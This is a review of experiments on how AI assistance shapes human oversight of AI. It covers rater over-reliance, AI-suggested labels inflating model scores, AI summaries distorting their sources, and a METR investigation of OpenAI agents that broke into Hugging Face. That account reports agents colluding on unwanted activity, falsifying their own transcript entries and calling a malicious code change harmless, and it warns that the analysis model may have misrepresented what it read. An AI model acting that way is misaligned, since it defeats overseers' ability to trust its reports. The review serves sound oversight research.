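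Bonuses for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, unaided raters scored about 61 percent without the bonus and 67 percent with it. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasons and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of over-reliance. Every display also made people slower, so the raters who went wrong were not simply approving the verdict to save time.

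### Deception, unsafe plans and other safety tasks

Checking a sentence against the web is simpler than most of what evaluators of AI systems do. Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them closer to safety work. In some, raters decided whether an AI's last message was deceptive, whether an agent's transcript was suspicious, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested reasoning, factual and cultural knowledge, or skill at judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a trial model scored below 70 percent, so that there would be many mistakes to catch.

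Between July and August 2026, 416 crowdworkers made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item under each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. In the first condition, the raters worked alone. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash broke the task into smaller questions, filled in answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the rater.

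| Help | Committee accuracy overall | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The help made little difference to the overall scores, but committees that had it did worse on the items Sonnet got wrong. Of about 1,370 such items, unaided committees answered roughly 500 correctly, and committees with Sonnet's candidates answered about 280 correctly.

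Shi and colleagues measured error correlation with the φ coefficient. The correlation was 0.41 between unaided people and the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. If someone could choose the right answer whenever either source had it, pairing a model with people would be 78 to 79 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for pairing the two models. People were a useful second source, even though they were slightly less accurate than either model, because they made different mistakes.

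Calculated from the published figures, φ is about 0.62 between Sonnet and the committees that saw its candidate answers, and about 0.68 between Gemini and the committees that used its smaller questions. The assisted committees' errors were therefore about as strongly correlated with the model's errors as another AI model's errors were.

In the household robot tasks, assisted committees missed more of the unsafe detailed plans than unaided committees did. Unaided committees recognised 89.7 percent of them, compared with 81.2 percent for committees given candidate answers and 84.9 percent for those given smaller questions. The assisted committees were more accurate on the safe plans. But only 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings for the robot tasks, against 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions, so a few unusually careful people among those 11 could account for some of the difference.

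### How the help led raters astray

Raters given several answers to choose between seldom picked the right one when Sonnet had ranked a wrong one highest, even though they couldn't see the ranking. Among those who chose from the list, only 11 percent picked the right answer in the deception task and 16 percent in the task about preferred replies.

One item from the deception task was a conversation about eating disorders. The AI told a user that people in the user's demographic group were statistically less likely to have one, thereby assuming that the user was male. When next asked the user's gender, it replied that it had no information about that. This reply is deceptive according to the answer key, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's favoured candidate was that the reply was truthful, and the correct reading appeared as an alternative. Two of the three raters who saw these candidates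 answered that the reply was not deceptive.

Raters were supposed to answer whichever of Gemini's smaller questions it had left blank. But Gemini filled in 96 percent of the answers to the questions about cultural knowledge, and in most sessions it left none for the rater, so people mostly reviewed Gemini's judgements instead.

The help could also lead raters to make mistakes that the model had not made. In one puzzle, raters had to name a Danish film director whose year of birth was a set number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the aided raters saw only its smaller questions, some with answers filled in. Each of the three aided raters started from a different filled-in answer and arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right one. Mistakes like these don't raise error correlation, but they make the human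 check worse.

### What the comparison can and cannot establish

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between conditions are observational and do not identify causal effects. They ran the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random, so more careful people may have ended up in the unaided groups. Each kind of help also came from only one model, so they cannot separate the effect of offering candidates from the effect of using Sonnet.

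Shi and colleagues classified items by whether the model had answered correctly on its own, but its advice to raters sometimes differed from that answer. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted. Committees with Sonnet's candidates scored 26 points lower than unaided ones on the factual questions, which may be due more to the assistant's lack of search than to people's deference. The mismatch between answers and advice probably reduces the difference in results between items the model got right and items it got wrong more than it creates it, since raters who follow bad advice on an item the model answered correctly alone lower the score for the items it got right.

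Shi and colleagues found and corrected a data-handling error that had produced most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on the cultural questions. The program that read the raters' answers had discarded a quarter of the unaided responses because people had formatted them differently, but almost none of the responses from raters who used Gemini's questions.

The pattern on right and wrong items is more reliable than any one of these numbers. It appears with both kinds of help, and it remains when Shi and colleagues analyze individual raters and weight all eight datasets equally. In that analysis, accuracy on the model's mistakes was about 11 to 13 points lower with help. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in a single experiment with separate groups, using a display that included a verdict and reasons.

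### How far the two studies agree

Differences in what people saw explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. In Jain's study, a well-designed assistant improved people's performance without reducing the corrections they made. In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of help led people to make far fewer corrections. Sonnet's candidates were verdicts with reasons attached, and Gemini's smaller questions mostly came with answers, so both resembled the displays that led Jain's raters to over-rely on the AI. Shi and colleagues did not test evidence without a conclusion, though they call it a promising starting point.

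The sizes of the effects are similar too. When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict and reasons lowered the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters by about 16 points, and the accuracy of Shi's committees fell by 16 and 14 points. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the studies differed. A guess had a good chance of being right in Jain's study, where the analysis reduced several possible ratings to accurate or inaccurate. Some of Shi's tasks had many possible answers, and unaided people were right on little more than a third of the items the model missed. Jain's figures are also for individuals rating sentences about which the AI was unsure, while Shi's are for committees judging items of every kind.

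A more important difference for AI evaluation is that a quotation from a web page comes from outside both the chatbot that wrote the sentence and the assistant that checked it. The assistant chose the quotation, but a rater who doubted it could open the page or run another search. For a transcript, the nearest equivalent would be an assistant that quotes the lines relevant to a question and gives their positions without interpreting them. An evaluator shown only "the agent edited the test file" could draw her own conclusion. But if the assistant omitted that line, she could find it only by reading the transcript herself, which takes far longer than a web search. And even after everyone has read a message, no outside source can settle whether it was deceptive.

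The fact-checking result supports withholding the AI's verdict when people can interpret the evidence and look for more. It gives little reason to expect the same benefit when people judge an agent's motives, because the hard part there is interpreting lines that everyone can see.

### When the AI's suggestions become the answer key

All of these experiments used an answer key that people had made without the assistant under test. Evaluators often have to produce such a key themselves, and may be tempted to have a model suggest labels for people to review. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the model's own score.

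In one experiment, 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from recorded community conversations, mainly about vaccines and Covid-19 in New York. They marked which of 20 themes each quotation contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either listed under the quotation, listed and marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form.

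Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions listed under the quotations. A Llama model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models had not changed between comparisons; the scores rose because people who had seen suggestions chose labels closer to the models' own.

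The usual quality checks, such as confidence, agreement and comprehension questions, would not have revealed the problem. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, and in the condition with highlighted themes all five agreed far more often. Workers with suggestions also failed the comprehension questions no more often than those without. Yet the theme of people basing their decision on data appeared in 19 of 200 quotations in the assisted labels, compared with 4 in the unaided ones. A researcher who used the assisted labels would have reported it as a common motive for getting vaccinated, though unaided readers had hardly found it. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't noticeably change how helpful they found them. The suggestions didn't save time either, although workers who saw them also had an extra question to answer.

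These labels are matters of interpretation, so the unaided workers were not necessarily right. GPT-4 may have recognised some themes that they overlooked, in which case 0.47 understates its ability. The 0.79 isn't evidence of this, because the score would have risen whether the suggestions were good or bad, as long as people accepted them. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided workers. On Shi and colleagues' tasks, too, the two models shared more errors with each other than with people. Using a different model to suggest the labels would therefore reduce the inflation less than one might hope.

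An AI evaluator runs the same risk if she tests an assistant on known cases that she built by approving its own labels.

### From crowdworkers to expert evaluators

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were crowdworkers who spent about an hour on short items. The results are direct evidence about one kind of AI evaluation, because developers and researchers regularly hire crowdworkers to rate model outputs. It is less clear how well the results apply to specialists who audit agents for a living.

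Expertise may change the result in either direction. People who know the subject have firmer grounds for rejecting bad advice. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, but leave open whether experts would be more resistant. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, but this result covers overall performance rather than how people handled the AI's mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. In Jain's study, however, the raters who became less accurate with the fullest display were the practised ones. They had become better at the task but no more resistant to the AI's verdict, though they had only a few extra sessions of practice and were not experts.

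A rater's skill also has to be judged against the difficulty of the material. A crowdworker can usually understand a sentence about lakes and look it up. A specialist reviewing a transcript of several million tokens knows far more, but she may be weaker relative to her AI assistant than the crowdworker was. She may be weaker still if the system she is evaluating does the work better than she can.

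Short experiments also give people little time to learn how an assistant tends to behave. Jain's raters each judged about 36 sentences in the main round. An hour-long experiment could not show the effects of using one assistant for a year, after which an evaluator may have learned that it overlooks altered tests, or may have seen it be right so often that she has stopped checking.

Failures were also far more common in these experiments than they usually are in practice. The AI was wrong on about 40 percent of Jain's 280 sentences and more than a third of Shi's items, whereas an agent might misbehave in one run out of a hundred. People who see a failure every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than an auditor reading her ninetieth harmless transcript, so the experiments may understate how much experts miss at work.

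The direction of the effect carries over best, along with the finding that warnings and money didn't remove it. Measuring the size of the effect requires testing the evaluators themselves on items whose answers somebody knows independently. Jain and colleagues expect such items to become harder to collect as models improve, because the experts who would label them may no longer be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

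## Experiments in which AI frames the question, summarises or picks sources

An assistant can influence people through the questions it suggests, the summaries it writes and the sources it selects, even if it gives no verdict. Researchers have studied all three, but mostly with freelancers, shoppers and web users rather than professional evaluators of AI.

### Research questions from the AI being checked

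*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could help people find its own mistakes by telling them what to look up. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and dealt with contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, or translation into Lojban, an invented language. The researchers wrote or reworded the questions so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the exact text.

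For each question, a participant first estimated the probability of each answer. She then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, with its reasoning, and revised her estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, she gave a final estimate. All participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. About half of the participants also received six research questions per item, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

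Participants who had these research questions were right 73 percent of the time, and those without them 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without looking anything up would have scored 75 percent.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people in both groups still became more confident in its answer after researching it, though less so than when it was right. GPT-4's research questions didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who had the questions accepted wrong answers as readily as the others did, and were slower to accept right ones.

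In their notes, several participants treated the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One explained that if her findings had disagreed with the AI on any of its research questions, its answer might have been wrong. Her findings agreed with the AI on all of them, so she accepted its answer.

Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but often very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 20 percent of wrong answers and, through misreading, for 2 percent of right ones. Someone who starts 75 percent confident and finds no contradiction should end up about 79 percent confident. If she finds one, her confidence should drop to about 23 percent. Averaged over wrong answers, her confidence should fall to about 68 percent. Research should therefore lower people's average confidence in wrong answers even if they rarely find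 a contradiction. In the experiment, confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or overlooked evidence that was there.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Part of the cause may be that GPT-4 learned from much the same text that people find online, so a misleading web page could have led both to a wrong answer. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, so a few cases like this would be enough to affect the average. The research questions can't have caused the rise, because it also happened among people who never saw them.

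### Why the research questions didn't help

Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review GPT-4's research questions for the 12 items it had got wrong. The experts judged only 39 percent of the questions, and 55 percent of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, likely to guide a non-expert to the right answer. Every list contained at least one useful question, but participants couldn't tell which questions were useful. Nobody measured how many useful questions people would have thought of by themselves, so GPT-4's may have been no worse than theirs.

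In the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues print one of GPT-4's lists of research questions. The task was to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 had argued that one translation used the word for "cry" and the other the word for "scream". The four questions it marked as high or medium priority were about whether words and phrases meant what it had said they meant. Only the two it marked as low priority went beyond its argument, for instance to whether there was a better way to express the sentence. Someone who works down such a list will check the steps the AI stated but may never reach the consideration it left out. The choice of what to observe is theory-laden here, because the assumptions behind the answer also determine what seems worth looking up.

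In Recchia and colleagues' first wave of 67 people, those with GPT-4's research questions did slightly worse than those without, at 72 percent against 74. The researchers then offered a second wave of 39 people $15 for nearly every correct answer, and the disadvantage disappeared. The bonus may explain this, but they also changed the instructions, and the second wave was small. Even with the bonus, people grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

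Another ten people researched the questions online without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The standard deviation of their scores was 12 points, compared with 4 points among people who saw GPT-4's answers but not its research questions. Scores would cluster like this if most people ended up with the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the group had only ten people and they weren't randomly assigned. But if the pattern is real, seeing the AI's answers left average accuracy unchanged and made people's own answers much less independent.

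### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments partly in response to an earlier, much more encouraging result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable model. One task used exam questions, many requiring specialised knowledge. The other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read a story in full.

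| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model did at its best. Bowman and colleagues suggested that the participants had learned to question it well. For example, they asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, or asked about each option separately and looked for inconsistencies. Only four people's results counted for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the model did, because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model.

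Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. This pattern, which also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, fits poorly with skilled questioning. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

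A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. The questions had four options, so someone who knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent alone, as the participants did. If she took the answers she didn't know from a model that was right 57 percent of the time, she would score about 76 percent, close to the 75.4 percent that participants scored with the model. This assumes that the model did equally well on the questions she knew and the ones she didn't, and the close match doesn't prove that anyone worked this way. People may also have written more messages because some questions were harder. But the gain could have arisen without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning.

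The strategy fails as oversight when models improve. In the calculation, the model makes 43 mistakes in 100 questions, and the person corrects about 18 of them because she knows the answers. If a better model makes only five mistakes and her knowledge is spread evenly, she corrects about two. Even two is optimistic, because a better model will probably have learned most of what she knows, so its remaining mistakes will be on questions where she defers to it. She would then score 95 percent without correcting anything, and would accept the model's answers to those five questions whether they were right or wrong.

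The results on the story questions are more encouraging for oversight. Recchia and colleagues found no connection there between a conversation's length and its success, and people scored 76.8 percent, somewhat above the 72 percent that the same calculation predicts. With only four people, part of that gap may be luck. But participants also reported checking the model's answers in ways that could have caught mistakes. They asked it to quote the passage containing the answer, or searched the story for a name it had mentioned, and then read the lines themselves. This resembles the fact-checking display that helped raters by showing them quotations without a verdict.

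In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues removed most of the advantage of prior knowledge. They gave 192 crowdworkers questions from the same specialised subjects, on which people scored only 55 percent alone. People who only chatted with a model scored 69 percent, while the model alone scored 75 percent. Those who read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before chatting scored 73 percent, which wasn't a significant improvement overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

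Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. The researchers caution that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently mistaken or competently deceptive.

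### How AI summaries change the original

AI summaries can make a limited finding sound general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three kinds of change:

- a statement about particular people became a statement about a whole category;
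- a result in the past tense became a claim in the present tense;
- a description of a result became a recommendation.

An evaluator could encounter the same change in a summary of safety tests. "The agent refused 46 of the 50 harmful requests we tried" might become "The agent refuses harmful requests".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked ChatGPT-4o for a simple summary of each, 65 summaries contained one. When they told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across the models they tested with several prompts, asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely. An evaluator therefore can't assume that asking an assistant to be careful will make its summaries more cautious.

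They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. For example, if 30 percent of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would mean that about 68 percent of the AI summaries did.

The comparison with experts included only models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Summaries of the abstracts by three versions of Anthropic's Claude did not differ significantly from the originals, although the newest version came close to a significant difference. Overgeneralisation therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted every broadened claim, whether or not other evidence supported it. This count suits an evaluator who wants to know what a document says, but it doesn't show how many summaries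 would have led a reader to a false belief.

Summaries can also change the tone of a text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. A fifth model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86 percent of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral. At most about 4 percent of the reviews and under 1 percent of the interviews switched between positive and negative.

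Even some of those changes may not be errors. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet, lists its faults, and ends by saying he is disappointed and will return it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but both seem negative. An inconsistent classifier would also report changes where the summary was faithful. The models were small or old by the standards of 2025, so the figure of about one in five may not apply to a current assistant.

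Alessa and colleagues measured omission only indirectly, by checking whether a summary resembled the beginning of a text much more than the middle. They found this in 5.94 percent of cases. When they told one model not to leave out any part of a review or change its tone, the share of summaries that favoured the beginning by this measure rose from 7 to 23 percent, and the share with a changed tone rose slightly. An instruction to be faithful also made ChatGPT-4o's summaries less faithful.

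Other studies differ on how AI summaries affect news. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 27 models and found that their summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, than summaries by people. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. Both results can be right, because a summary can be accurate and less partisan than its source and still change the emphasis. An evaluator needs to know if the original story was alarming, even though a news reader may welcome a calmer version.

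### Whether altered summaries change decisions

Studies of texts can't show whether people act on the differences. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 people and four products sold on Amazon. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

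The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements by hand, so that one version described a camera's autofocus as fast and the other as slow. On average, participants' ratings of the product moved 0.64 points in the direction of the summary, and their likelihood of buying it moved almost as much.

According to Wang and colleagues' statistical model, ratings moved about 0.9 points towards the summary when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of the summary's position as anchoring, but some of it may be sensible, because a summary should add little for someone who has just read reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, perhaps because the seller's description had already given people a good impression,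 leaving less room for their ratings to rise.

Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. An evaluator who says she relied mainly on the transcript may be mistaken in the same way, so her account is weak evidence that a summary didn't influence her.

The experiment shows that a summary that reverses the tone of its source can sway people. If Alessa and colleagues' figures are typical, real summaries seldom do that and far more often make smaller changes. Neither study tested whether these smaller changes also affect decisions, since Alessa and colleagues did not test readers and Wang and colleagues did not use naturally occurring distortions.

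An experiment on web search suggests that people don't distrust a summary because of its slant. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 1,200 people saw search results with an AI summary that emphasised either harms or health benefits. They trusted both kinds about equally and found those emphasising harms slightly more useful. Moving the summary from the top of the page to the middle made no detectable difference to either judgement.

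### How AI affects which sources people see

Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI summaries of search results gave some sources too much prominence, and people who saw a summary were less likely to click on the links below it. They also describe an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of polarised social media discussions led people to believe that the discussions were balanced. Similarly, someone who reads a single summary of several evaluators' comments might not notice that the evaluators disagreed sharply.

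Conversation may add a problem, because an assistant responds to what the user already believes. In 2024, Sharma, Liao and Xiao studied how search systems built on language models affect the range of information people look for. Alessa and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language models can reinforce users' existing opinions.

Bowman and colleagues' participants similarly noticed that the model accepted their corrections, which was useful when they were right, but sometimes went along with their misunderstandings too. Some participants also got better answers about the stories by building a fact they had already confirmed into the question, such as "Tell me why Maitland was not at the party." But an evaluator who asks "Why did the agent's tool fail?" before she knows that it did may get a list of plausible causes and never learn that the tool worked. Traditional search results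 also depend on the wording of the query, but they usually include several documents by different authors, any of which may contradict the premise.

The experiments described here offer only rough comparisons between AI help and ordinary search. Si and colleagues compared a model with a search engine, but they tested the model's explanations rather than its choice of sources. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the ten unassisted people used only web search, but the other participants also searched the web after reading GPT-4's answer. Neither comparison shows whether people ask a conversational assistant more one-sided questions than a search engine, or whether their beliefs change more as a result.

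### AI agents that ignore the evidence they gather

An assistant can also find the right evidence and then fail to use it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), using AI agents doing research tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example about which ions a solution contained. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and completed over 25,000 runs.

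Ríos-García and colleagues had a model label the steps in the agents' transcripts, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction and updating a belief. A second round of labelling marked which steps drew on which others. The researchers counted evidence as ignored if an agent gathered a result and went on without incorporating it, which happened in 68 percent of transcripts. The agent never updated a belief in 71 percent of transcripts, and it used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis in only 7 percent.

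The 68 percent is the share of traces in which the pattern occurred, not the share of results that agents ignored. A trace could be included even if the agent used nine results and ignored only one. The pattern was also not necessarily harmful in every case, since a result that confirms a step has worked may not require the agent to change anything. The rate was 82 percent on tasks with a set procedure, where agents generally did well, and 60 percent on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, where they did worse.

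The labels are also open to doubt because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models being studied, assigned them. The count could be too low if Claude overlooked the same things the agents did, or too high if it missed cases where an agent used a result without mentioning it.

The figure describes what agents did with their own results, not how well an assistant chooses sources for a person. But it points to a failure that a list of sources would not reveal. An assistant might open the transcript in which an agent altered a test, cite it, and still write a conclusion that ignores the alteration. A reader who saw the citation would reasonably assume that the assistant had taken the transcript into account. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that checking only final results can't detect these failures, because an agent can ignore evidence and still reach a correct answer.

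### Which influences a reader can notice

Altered summaries are the best supported of the three kinds of influence. Peters and Chin-Yee, Alessa and colleagues, and Pastorino and Moosavi all found them across several models, and Wang and colleagues showed in a randomised experiment that summaries can change people's judgements. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment is good evidence that one set of AI-written research questions didn't help, but much weaker evidence that such questions do harm. The evidence against using AI to pick sources comes mostly from studies of search results and of agents working alone, and there is little direct evidence about how it changes people's conclusions.

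AI-written questions are easier to inspect than AI summaries or source selection, because the reader can see the whole list. She can check whether every question merely tests a claim the assistant made, though she may not know enough to think of a better one. Summaries are harder to inspect. "The agent refuses harmful requests" should prompt her to ask how many requests somebody tried, but she may see no sign that a summary left out an event or softened the tone. Source selection is the hardest to inspect, because a list of good sources looks the same whether or not the assistant passed over a better one.

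Framing is also the only one of the three that these experiments tested with people judging an AI's work. Recchia and colleagues' participants assessed GPT-4's answers, and Shi and colleagues used AI-written questions, mostly with answers already filled in, on safety tasks. Wang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, judged cameras and dog leashes. To test whether summaries affect evaluators in the same way, researchers could give several groups the same transcripts, including some in which tests are known to have been altered, and vary only whether the summary states the alteration plainly, describes it mildly or omits it. To test selection, they could keep reading time the same and vary whether an assistant, a keyword search or a random draw chose the transcripts.

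## How AI evaluators use AI tools now, and what standards require

Professional evaluators already rely on AI assistants for far more reading than the participants in these experiments did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behavior. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the three worked and which of their AI assistants' mistakes they caught.

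### Three people and over 70,000 messages

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The agents had left messages for each other on a shared board, and OpenAI supplied a copy with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files. Pieced together, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

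They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. These analysis agents often directed large groups of sub-agents. Sol searched every transcript twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, such as trying to deceive people or helping other agents. It listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening in each, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project. Analysis agents also built software for browsing the transcripts, prepared figures and wrote up incidents.

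The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of the transcripts. An analysis agent usually pointed them to these parts, but they also read some random passages and some that OpenAI's researchers suggested. AI therefore helped select and summarize the material, and to some extent frame it, since AI also helped write the scale for rating importance.

The assistant was also closely related to the systems it was helping to evaluate. About 5 percent of the agents involved were copies of Sol, and nearly all the others were copies of an internal OpenAI research model. METR warns that Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, so it might have misrepresented what it read. The investigators noticed no misrepresentation but are not confident they would have detected it.

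### How the investigators checked the assistants' work

Their most informative check tested whether they had the right transcripts. On the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent could trace only three of those, which suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity, and invited the investigators back to study a fuller set.

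With about 1,300 transcripts, the analysis agent traced 93 of 100 randomly drawn messages to the exact actions that produced them, found a likely source for six more, and failed on one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. One failure in a sample of 100 can't quite establish that, because the true share could be about 95 percent, but the improvement on 30 percent is beyond doubt.

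This check worked even though an AI did the searching. The investigators drew the messages at random, so the sample didn't depend on an assistant's judgment of what was important. A person could look up each action the agent reported finding. If the agent missed a match, the transcripts would look less complete than they were, which would make the investigators more cautious.

OpenAI later searched the same 285 transcripts more thoroughly and found the source of six of the 15 messages about the attack, so the agent's first search had missed at least three. This is a rare case where someone can count what an assistant missed, but six messages are far too few for a reliable miss rate.

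The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. To check their method, they compared their estimates with the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI retrieved. As with the thermometers, the check required a few measurements from another source.

### Errors that came to light late

An analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol reported ten examples in the sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human, but only three to six were real.

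False alarms like these are fairly easy to catch because the investigators can read every example that the assistant reports, but missed cases are harder to find. An early sweep for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators came across some examples in follow-up analysis and had Sol search specifically for that behaviour, which led them to at least 96 cases.

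Sol's summaries could also be too charitable. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to another organisation's code and described it as harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and suspects that other summaries in the report may be too charitable for the same reason.

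Asking Sol again therefore made the account even less accurate, in METR's view. The investigators corrected it only because they had formed their own view of what the agent had done.

For many other incidents, the investigators could not read the transcript closely enough to confirm the summary. They had used AI assistants because there was too much to read, but the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

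METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that nobody could have completed a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Both claims are plausible, so it is useful to ask which of METR's findings depend most on Sol's judgement.

The number of messages on the board depends relatively little on Sol's judgment, because the investigators could count entries and reassemble files by fixed rules. But Sol had to recognise reasoning about hiding from people in order to report it, so the finding that agents seldom reasoned this way depends heavily on Sol's judgment. A low count could mean that such reasoning was rare or that Sol rarely noticed it. METR therefore says that its scans can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

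The list of mistakes can't be turned into an error rate either, because it leaves out the errors that nobody caught. Investigators could publish a list like this one whether they had caught nine in ten of their assistants' errors or one in ten. Such a list gives readers good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show how often the assistants are wrong. Measuring the rate would require people to read some transcripts in full without help. At 250 words a minute, one transcript of a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read, so a sample of 20 would take about 1,000 hours.

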